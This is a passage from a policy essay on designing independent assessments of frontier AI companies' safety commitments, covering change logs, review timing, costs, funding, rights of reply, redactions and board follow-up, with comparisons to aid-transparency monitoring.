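Follow-up should start with the wording of the promise. Companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn, so the text shouldn't be permanent. It would be enough to judge each release by the version in force when testing began, and to keep a public log that gives the reason for every change and marks the ones that weaken a promise. A company could add a new precaution at any time, but a weaker promise would apply only to later models. However, a company that must disclose when it weakens a promise may prefer to make a vague one that it never has to weaken. Its lawyers may also call most changes clarifications. Outsiders can dispute a label by comparing versions, but they can't do much about vagueness unless the scheme excludes thresholds that two readers interpret differently.

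A scheme probably needs both a short report before each release and a fuller review of the company perhaps twice a year. With scheduled reviews alone, some models would come and go unexamined. But a company may also use a powerful model internally for weeks or months before customers see it, and some of the worst risks arise during that time. Partly for this reason, METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole, combined into public assessments of the industry. Companies will object that a release can't wait for an assessor. This is fair if the assessor is slow, but three days is too short for a real check, and the published record should show how many days the company allowed.

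Such checks would cost far more than the Aid Transparency Index. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks. Six checks of that size in a year would take more than three full-time staff for one company, and about 40 for the twelve companies with frameworks. Large developers could easily pay for this, but finding enough qualified people may be harder. Some releases need less work, and an assessor should be faster the second time it checks a company.

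The source of an assessor's funding matters as much as the amount. Aid monitoring stopped and started partly because donors and foundations could decline to fund the next round. A pooled fund, with contributions scaled to revenue and fixed several years ahead, would stop any one company from punishing an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money. It would not help if all the companies decided to stop funding the assessor, and an assessor that depends on the industry's money has a reason to keep the industry fairly content. Government money would remove that incentive, but a new administration can cut it, as happened to American aid agencies in 2025. A mix of sources is probably safest, though harder to run.

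A company should also have a right of reply. It should see the draft, correct errors of fact and publish its own response beside the findings. Unlike donors in DAC reviews, it should not edit the findings. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes early. However, a company can use the reply period to prepare its publicity, or to repair only the fault that the assessor found. A fixed period, such as two weeks, would limit the first problem. If a finding would help attackers, the assessor should wait to publish it until the company has repaired the flaw, with a final date after which the assessor can at least disclose that a serious problem exists.

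Publication rights are harder, because companies have real secrets. METR's experience suggests that, at a minimum, an assessor should always be free to state how much the company removed and whether the assessor's conclusions depend on the removed material. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a risk report were justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. In November 2026, METR had to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without these statements, readers could not have known that the November 2026 document offered much less evidence than the other two.

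The security objection is that every outsider with access could leak information. METR (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed even within METR, and limits who knows what. This reduces the risk, though companies have to trust METR to follow its own rules. Another objection is that having to disclose dangers may discourage a company from looking for them. METR acknowledges this in a preliminary note that pulseaugur summarises, and suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This would protect secrets, but it would do less to reduce the incentive not to look. To address that incentive, the scheme has to require certain tests, so that a missing result shows that the company didn't run a test it was supposed to.

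Someone must also answer the findings. The accord's board committee is a natural choice because it can overrule managers who want to release a model. It could reply to each finding in writing within perhaps 60 days, stating what the company will do and by when, or why it disagrees. The next assessment would begin with what the company had done, and would rate full and partial fixes separately, because DAC reviews have shown that "partially implemented" can cover a wide range of progress. Critics could reasonably call this more paperwork. The committee may also side with the managers, because it answers to shareholders, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no penalty for doing so. Sending the findings to a regulator would help where one has the power to act, as in California or the European Union.

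All these requirements could lead companies to promise less or sign nothing. This is the most serious objection, because the promises are voluntary and several companies have already weakened theirs. A scheme could start with light demands and tighten them later, but the Global Partnership's history is evidence against making them too light. Donors loosened the terms at Busan to attract China and India, and both disengaged anyway. That is only one case, though, and those governments had other reasons to stay out.

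An alternative is to assess companies that refuse to take part, so that their refusal is visible. Publish What You Fund scored the 18 donor governments that declined to pay for its Index, using what they had published. A scheme for AI could cover every company with a frontier model, whether or not it had signed any commitments. This would be somewhat unfair to a company that tests carefully but publishes little, so the results should distinguish "no evidence" from "not done". Such a company could improve its result by giving an assessor access.
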